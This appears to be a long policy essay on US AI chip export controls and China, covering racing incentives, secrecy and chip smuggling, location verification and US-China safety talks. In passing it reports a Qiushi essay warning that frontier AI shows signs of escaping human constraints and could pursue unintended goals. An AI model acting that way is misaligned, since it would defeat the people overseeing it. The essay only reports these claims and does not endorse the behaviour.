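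Kwon reports that the RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, that commercial deliveries should start in early 2027, and that Chinese companies want it mainly for running finished models. Beijing has tried to reserve that work for Chinese chips. If officials let in as many RTX PRO 5500s as Nvidia can supply, easing the shortage has probably become more important to them than protecting Huawei.

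The refusal also makes it harder to estimate how much the controls have held China back. Two million H200s would have had two and a half times the computing power of China's official total for mid-2025. Nvidia could not have delivered them all at once, but part of the American lead in 2026 resulted from the Chinese government's refusal. The controls contributed to that part only if Beijing would have accepted American chips had Washington never withheld them.

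The H20 and H200 episodes don't show whether China would have restricted imports without the US controls, because China had already lost its supply once before either offer. Its earlier behavior is mixed evidence. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years, so it was already keeping American technology out of government before the chip controls. Private companies, however, could buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they liked until Washington first restricted sales in late August 2022. The controls may have ended Beijing's willingness to allow this. But in 2022 China also had few AI chips of its own worth protecting, and it was less clear how much such chips might matter because ChatGPT had not yet been released. Even with uninterrupted supplies, Beijing might have begun to restrict imports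 once Huawei had a chip good enough to sell.

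## Have the controls made either country race harder?

The Chinese government and Chinese laboratories seem to want different things from AI, and the controls may have affected them differently. The government left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of chips, which it would hardly have done if it were determined to build the most powerful AI before anyone else. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that his company existed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only a lack of computing power was holding it back.

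### What the Chinese government wants from AI

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, held a study session on AI in October 2018 and did not hold another until 25 April 2025. At the second, Xi Jinping told officials to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and give priority to applications, according to Beijing Review's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Business Recorder quotes him as saying China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts". He also asked for better Chinese chips and software, new laws and monitoring of AI risks, according to CSET's translation of the official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

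The plans that followed were mostly about using AI, even though that language suggests a race. The numerical targets in the AI Plus plan of August 2025 are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. They use the phrase "extraordinary measures" only for chips and other technologies in which China depends on other countries.

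In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen experts interviewed, says Xi sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries. He says China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't interpret every development by asking whether AGI is close. But he also calls AI "far and away" the technology they care about most, so their emphasis on applications doesn't mean a lack of effort.

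Beijing's handling of the H200 supports Sheehan's reading, because for months officials prioritized the Chinese chip industry over how fast Chinese companies could train models.

### What the laboratories want

Chinese laboratory heads sound much more like their American counterparts. For *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) obtained the record of Liang's meeting with investors, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. Liang said that DeepSeek's only main line of work was AGI and that its products were by-products. He expected the next big step to be models that keep learning, followed by models that develop their own successors.

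Liang said DeepSeek's models were smaller than the Americans', but not by choice. He estimated that the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese models used only tens of billions. Training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster in Inner Mongolia with about 160,000 Ascend chips.

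According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang estimated that DeepSeek had about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, a longer lag than public tests suggest. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that he wanted to cut the gap to six months and then three. He was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to blame the lag on a shortage that money might fix. He also said his staff seldom work overtime because research needs a relaxed atmosphere.

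Other laboratories talk in similar terms. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most observers believe, though he called himself an outlier. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If so, they may take less care because they expect others to do that work, rather than because they fear losing.

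The controls make Chinese laboratories' intentions hard to infer from their behaviour, because a company that trains small models for lack of chips looks the same from outside as one that doesn't want to race. The shortage may even have changed some of what Chinese researchers want. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. She suggests that each country pictures a future that suits what it already has, and China has factories but few chips.

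### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people intended and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

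The essay recommends that governments keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, and that they begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. It does not propose slowing AI development. It attributes a continuing fall in trust between the major powers to repeated unilateral export controls. The United States announced its rule on rented chips the same day, so the essay was presumably not a reply to it.

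Two months earlier, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had found that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Officials who think this have little reason to slow down, and they may suspect the motives of foreigners who ask them to. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The controls can only have strengthened that suspicion, since they are meant to hold back Chinese AI.

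### Chinese aims set against the dates of the controls

If the controls made China race harder, China should have changed its aims or spending after the controls began. The table lists some of the main Chinese steps beside the nearest American ones.

| Date | Chinese step | Nearest American restriction or relaxation | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | None on AI chips | AlphaGo's victories over human Go champions |
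| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Temporary ban on sales to ZTE that spring | The 2017 plan |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting asks officials to pay attention to AGI | First chip controls, six months earlier | ChatGPT, five months earlier |
| January 2025 | New state AI fund of 60 billion yuan | Memory controls and AI Diffusion Rule | The worldwide AI boom |
| April 2025 | Second Politburo study session | H20 sales stopped | New tariffs and DeepSeek's success |
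| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | H20 sales allowed again | Earlier government work reports that promoted AI Plus |
| October 2025 | Five-year plan proposals | Rule on companies owned by listed firms | The regular planning cycle |

China's ambition to lead the world in AI predates the first chip controls by five years. In 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China should lead in AI theory and control the core technologies itself. The government's interest in AGI is newer, but the release of ChatGPT is at least as good an explanation for it as the controls are. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the 2023 statement about AGI may have been less ambitious than it looks in English.

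The controls more clearly affected China's drive for self-reliance in chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) linked this drive to Chinese leaders' view that the world is increasingly hostile and to preparation for a possible conflict over Taiwan. The AI Plus plan appeared weeks after Washington relaxed the rules on the H20, so the timing does not suggest that loosening made Beijing less ambitious.

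### Who said it was a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argues that the idea of China racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same case. According to that passage, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the stronger versions of the race story appear almost only in the West, often among people who gain from investment or weaker regulation. The passage describes the real race to AGI as one among companies based mainly in the United States.

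The commission's report fits this argument rather well. The commission attributed China's push into new technologies to a desire for growth, superpower status and self-sufficiency. On the next page, it advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's case has weakened since 2025. The transcript of Liang's meeting is from May 2026. In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), with China's state AI fund among the investors. Thompson also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement. But this evidence is much more about companies and researchers than about the leadership, and DeepSeek raised less than a tenth of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Several Chinese laboratories now seem to be trying to reach the frontier with their government's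 help, though AGI does not seem to be the government's main goal.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a false belief in a race could still start one. The consultant Paul Triolo calls the AI arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Thompson often hears the reasoning that drives it, which is that America would have to slow down to stay safe, but it cannot unless China does, and China won't.

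A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, made nearly the same argument from the other side in September 2026. He wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates his post, which went viral in China. Liu also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he expected a few companies to keep the best systems for themselves. In the racing model, this is enmity. Anthropic is a prominent supporter of the chip controls, but the passages Zhang quotes do not mention them.

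Sheehan thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would be better off if both held back but neither dares to go first. But he doubts that superintelligence would give the winner permanent dominance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would all be over if the United States lost AI to China, but Sheehan finds that nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept. If he is right, both governments are overestimating what the winner would gain and have less reason to cut corners than they believe.

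### Did the controls calm the Americans?

In the United States, the sense of a race came before the controls and helped produce them. In March 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, devoted half its report to "winning the technology competition" and recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Triolo traces the controls to that thinking and to AI safety researchers' proposals to govern AI by limiting computing power. He also notes Dario Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though Amodei now wants democracies to get to AGI first.

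Americans talked more about a race after 2022, though one might expect them to have talked less if the controls had reassured them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes company representatives linking fast, lightly regulated development to American values, and senators adopting the idea. At another hearing in May 2025, as Abiri records, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The administration's AI Action Plan of that July had "Winning the Race" in its title and called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, so officials clearly saw no tension between denying China chips and speeding up development at home. By September 2026 President Trump was insisting both that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United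 States was ahead.

Nobody can say how Americans would have talked without the controls. They might have been more frightened if China had built the largest cluster first. The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model gives some idea of what happens when the American lead seems to shrink. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised R1, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so any acceleration was slight.

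Anthropic's Jack Clark was calmer that May, saying DeepSeek had been overhyped but might become a closer competitor if it could get as much computing power as it wanted. This is the best sign that the controls reassured anyone, though Anthropic had been lobbying for them.

### China as an argument against rules

The supposed race has been useful to American companies that want less regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's argument that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. At the hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

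These arguments did not depend much on how strict the controls were. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Three days later he signed an executive order against state AI laws, partly because he said the country was in a race with its adversaries. If the administration had really feared that a few state laws would lose the country its lead, it would presumably have worried more about China getting two million H200s.

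Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that Washington has consistently been racing, because it has repeatedly loosened the controls. But Howard Lutnick and David Sacks defended selling chips to China as a way to keep it dependent on American technology. Loosening the controls could therefore be part of a race for customers, even if it makes little sense in a race to build AGI first.

Arguing that the US must compete with China does not always prevent regulation either. In 2026 the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos alarmed the White House so much that it began, in effect, to require companies to get approval before releasing frontier models, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese models were only months behind at the time.

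### Simulated reactions to the controls

Some researchers have had language models play governments and companies to try to work out how the real ones respond to such policies. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the October 2022 controls as its running example, with models playing 13 of the actors involved. Each model gets a file, drawn from public records, on what its actor had said and done before a certain date. The models then predict their actors' responses, either alone or after several rounds of messages in which they can propose joint action.

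The exercise provides little evidence about racing because the 15 kinds of action models can choose from, such as building, funding, lobbying and restricting, do not include speeding up or cutting back on safety. The benchmark scores predictions of whether a measure passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them, but not predictions of actions. Models that could talk to one another predicted these outcomes no better than a single model trained on the records.

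A more basic problem with the 2022 example is that the models were trained on text written after the controls, including accounts of China's retaliation. When the simulated China retaliates, the models may just be reproducing those accounts. Le and colleagues hide later events from the files but acknowledge that they cannot remove them from a model's training. They test their predictions on measures from 2024 onwards, so the 2022 case is only an illustration and at best shows what the models predict.

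*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, China falls behind for lack of chips and responds in mid-2026 by nationalising its AI research and concentrating its chips in one huge site. Events have gone differently so far. In mid-2026 DeepSeek was selling shares to Tencent, JD.com and other investors and preparing to list on the stock market. The scenario was meant to describe a plausible future, so this miss doesn't rule out that chip controls could lead China to centralise its AI research, but four years of controls had not yet done so.

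### What commercial competition explains

Most of the American acceleration would probably have happened without any Chinese rival. Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because it was worried about OpenAI. Microsoft announced its 2025 spending plan for AI data centers on 3 January, more than two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about 2% of American GDP in 2026, five times the Manhattan Project's share in 1944, but they are motivated by profit and fear of one another. Fear of China seems to have had more influence on regulation than on these budgets.

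In China, commercial competition explains a good part of the effort too. Alibaba announced its three-year spending plan in February 2025, when DeepSeek had just overtaken it at home and Alibaba's chief executive was calling AGI the company's main goal. Liang told investors that too many Chinese companies were building large models and that three or four would be enough for a price war. Liu felt he had to keep up with other companies, but those could as easily have been Chinese as American.

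Commercial motives are a much weaker explanation for why Chinese companies adapt their software to Huawei's chips, or why the government spends so much on factories that make worse chips at higher cost. In both cases, the controls did make China try harder. But that effort goes into replacing what the United States withheld, and in the short run it takes engineers and money away from building better models.

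## Have the controls made Chinese AI development more secret?

When a Chinese company replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, foreigners can no longer estimate its computing power from Nvidia's sales. The controls have also given people who trade in American chips a reason to hide what they buy. But they do not seem to have made Chinese research much more secret, since Chinese laboratories have kept publishing models and methods.

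### Why other governments need to count the chips

The United States built far more missiles than it needed in the early 1960s, partly because it could not see how few the Soviets had. It could make the same mistake with chips. An American official who suspects that China has a large hidden cluster will find it hard to support slowing down at home, even if the cluster doesn't exist. Visibility can also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can cut their precautions when they learn that the race is close. But without visibility, neither government could check whether the other was keeping an agreement to limit training.

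Such an agreement would need a nearly complete count of computing power. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about three months at 40% of its peak speed, which is typical for large training runs. That cluster would equal only 4% of China's official computing total for mid-2025, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the country's computing power to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. Visiting only known sites would not be enough. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they relied on routine inspections of facilities.

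### Hidden purchases and hidden factories

Smuggling is the clearest case of secrecy caused by the controls, because buyers would not need to hide these purchases if they were legal. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, so the group showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

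Nvidia used to deny that diversion was happening. On 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it was happening. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) treats this as a confession that Nvidia did the smuggling, but Huang doesn't admit that in the testimony quoted there.

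Outsiders are unsure how many chips even DeepSeek has, though it is probably the most closely studied Chinese laboratory. SemiAnalysis's estimate was more than twice the figure that Liang Wenfeng reportedly gave investors, but the estimate included the parent company's chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was also using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but Nvidia called that account far-fetched.

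Huawei hides its suppliers for a somewhat different reason. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned that Huawei was assembling a secret network of chip factories. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more under other companies' names, which would let it buy American equipment indirectly. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and had lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, so it would have had this motive even without the wider controls of October 2022. If the American rule on companies owned by listed firms returns in January, it will give Huawei another reason to disguise what it owns.

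Chinese secrecy about supercomputers also began before the AI chip controls. In June 2019 BIS listed the institute behind the Sunway machines. By 2021 Chinese teams had built two supercomputers that could perform a quintillion operations per second, before the United States had one. The teams never entered them in the public Top500 ranking, which Sunway TaihuLight once led. The usual explanation is that they wanted to avoid more sanctions. The project to build an EUV machine in Shenzhen was even more secretive. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers worked there under false names.

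### Silence about training hardware

Chinese developers vary in how much they disclose about the chips they use to train their models. For V3, DeepSeek disclosed the type and number of chips and how long they ran. In June 2025 MiniMax reported that it had used 512 H800s for three weeks to train the reasoning abilities of its M1 model. A month later Moonshot said it had trained Kimi K2 on H800s but did not say how many. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 did not give the type or number of chips used for the main training run.

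The chips they named were ones that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. A company's silence about its hardware is weak evidence that it did anything illegal. A company with smuggled chips would leave them out of its report, so the controls may well explain some of the silence. But OpenAI, which had no export rule to worry about, also refused to describe the hardware behind GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

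### Travel limits on researchers

The timing of China's travel limits on AI researchers matches other events more closely than it matches the chip controls. In March 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might have them detained, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request in 2018.

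The travel limits became stricter in 2026. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. In September it began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. The same month, AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

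Bloomberg's sources said officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reports that some leading Chinese researchers have faced limits on travel abroad for years. The chip controls may have made Beijing value its engineers more, but poaching and leaks would be enough to explain the travel limits.

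Whatever caused them, the limits reduce what foreigners can learn informally. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, discusses how visa rules, export controls and travel scrutiny are splitting the movement of AI talent. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the know-how that people pass on by working together and seldom write down.

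### Why Chinese laboratories still publish

Chinese laboratories published much more after October 2022 than before, which suggests that the controls did not make Chinese AI development more secret in general. DeepSeek released the weights of V3, R1 and V4 with detailed accounts of how it built them. In March 2025 it even reported that it had used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips to serve V3 and R1 over one day. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and DeepSeek published its software for Huawei's chips in December.

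Outsiders can learn more from these releases about individual models than about China's total computing power. Foreign researchers can use them to estimate how much computation went into a model, and can test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities on their own machines. But neither the estimates nor the tests show how many other chips the developer has or what unreleased models it is training.

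The chip shortage may have encouraged some of this openness, because when a company gives its model away, others can supply the chips to run it. Foreign businesses that will not send their data to China can also run an open-weight model themselves.

Other evidence suggests that the scarcity of chips was not the main reason Chinese companies released their models openly. Tsinghua University released the weights of its model GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Baidu faced the same chip rules as its rivals but kept its best models closed until 2025, when DeepSeek's success pushed it to open them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was partly a matter of culture and helped attract talented people. Scarcity probably made open release more attractive to companies that already had reasons to choose it.

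### Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. This was a smaller change than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, which contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. The only earlier open-weight model in the Max line was Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

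Alibaba still described Qwen4-Max's architecture and said that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion per token. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that the company will release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4, pre-training took about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. This is only a guess because Alibaba did not disclose the number of tokens, so outsiders can learn less from its disclosures than from DeepSeek's.

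Alibaba probably closed Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons. It sells access to the model through its own cloud, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the model outscored Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. The better a model is, the more its owner loses by letting competitors run it for free. Alibaba launched the model on the day the United States announced its rule on rented chips, so it is unlikely to have closed the model in response. If other Chinese companies also close their best models as they approach the frontier, the rest of the world will know much less about Chinese AI, whatever happens to the controls.

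### Counting chips made in China

Huawei's chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and its chips appear in Taiwan's customs records. Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it sells, most of the newer ones never cross a border, and outsiders don't know how many of SMIC's dies work. Cottier and Bye therefore had to rely on satellite photographs for Horinger, and their highest estimate was about four times their lowest. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, but a country could spread its chips over many smaller sites.

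Huawei has become more open about its chips' specifications. After saying little about its chips for years, it published a three-year plan for the Ascend line in September 2025, with expected speeds and memory. Foreign governments therefore know roughly how good a new Ascend chip is, but they don't know how many Huawei can make.

The rule of November 2026 could further reduce what the United States can see of Chinese AI development. The operator of a foreign data center that rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese company at least knows who its customer is, and the operator's government can ask for that information. If the company moves the same work to Huawei's chips in China, the United States loses that source of information. But some of the loss results from Beijing's own choice, because when it refused most H200s, it also kept out the user checks that came with them.

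### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification checks whether an American chip is where its owner claims. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is a poor way to do this because people can fake the signals, and the real ones often can't get through a data center's walls. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

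A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows that no other chip replied. The landmark measures the round trip and halves it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example of using signal delay to estimate a chip's distance from a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers away. That range includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the result only shows that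 the chip might be in China. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method is better at showing that a chip is nearby than that it is far away.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the principle on a rented machine. Response times ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They think such a system could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

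The method works only while a chip is running and connected, and IAPS accepts that a capable government could probably spoof the method. Smugglers could also keep a chip from responding. But if officials had a register of exported chips, they could count the ones that stopped responding to get a rough upper limit on how many had gone missing. They now have to guess that number from trade statistics.

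### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. The bill's central requirement, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a way of checking whether exported chips had illegally gone to countries of concern. Timed messages are one option, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman objects that these inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. The replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest that this is a serious weakness.

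The chip industry and the bill's sponsors disagree about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, though in December 2025 it had announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers.

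In July 2026 senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. China's embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, but the quoted statement did not mention tracking (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed a slate of chip bills for the defence act (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The slate probably includes the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet passed it.

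### Reassurance or spying

IAPS says location checks help a chip's owner prove where the chip is without intrusive monitoring. A company in Malaysia could use them to show that it had not passed its chips on, and Washington might then allow it to buy chips more freely. The checks reveal only a rough location, not who is using the chip or for what.

Chinese officials have reasons to see them differently, as the Chinese regulator's backdoor allegations against the H20 showed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would let an outside authority "take policy actions based on a chip's location". IAPS itself mentions remotely locking or slowing chips as a later possibility. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only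 that nobody may read the law as requiring them, while a suspicious buyer would want a promise that the chip contains none.

Avellar and Grunewald hope that governments could later use the same methods to monitor an international agreement. The bill would be a one-sided start, because it would help the United States look for American chips in China without giving China any information about American data centers. It also would not cover Huawei's chips, which will matter more as they replace Nvidia's. Other governments could count those only if China built a similar function into them, and China would presumably ask for equal access to information about American chips.

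## Have the controls stopped the two governments from cooperating on AI safety?

The controls have not stopped American and Chinese officials from discussing AI, and several of their meetings took place within weeks of a new restriction. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But they have not agreed to any limits on AI development, so the controls may still be keeping cooperation shallow.

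| Date | Official contact on AI | Nearest American step on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | BIS tightened the rules 15 days earlier |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | The tighter rules took effect two days later |
| 14 May 2024 | First official talks, in Geneva | Washington revoked some licences to supply Huawei a week earlier |
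| 16 November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Memory controls followed 16 days later |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a new dialogue | BIS confirmed later that month that the controls cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on an incident channel | The rule on rented chips followed seven weeks later |
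| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | The rule on rented chips, announced three days earlier, took effect that day |

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there on the risks of advanced AI. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

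Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, after American officials had said they would not negotiate over their technology controls. Afterwards the United States called them "candid and constructive" and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China also said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That August, diplomats agreed to arrange a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports, but it did not happen before Biden left office.

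The most concrete result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, so China kept negotiating throughout the year after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. The statement has no way to check compliance and may not have required either side to change its plans. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) fairly describes the results of the official talks as modest.

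### The gap after Geneva

The two governments then held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. The timing might suggest the controls were to blame, since Washington restricted memory chip exports in December 2024 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule the following month.

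But the new American administration's lack of interest explains the gap better. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and said they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. China was still offering to cooperate in July, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, though on China's own terms and in a forum it hoped to lead.

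Loosening the controls did not restart the dialogue either. Washington promised to allow H20 sales again in July 2025 and approved the H200 in December, but officials began exploring new AI talks only in spring 2026. According to the same article, Claude Mythos had alarmed both governments. At their summit in Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. Fear of what AI could do seems to have mattered more to both governments than the chip rules.

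### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators in New York. He proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

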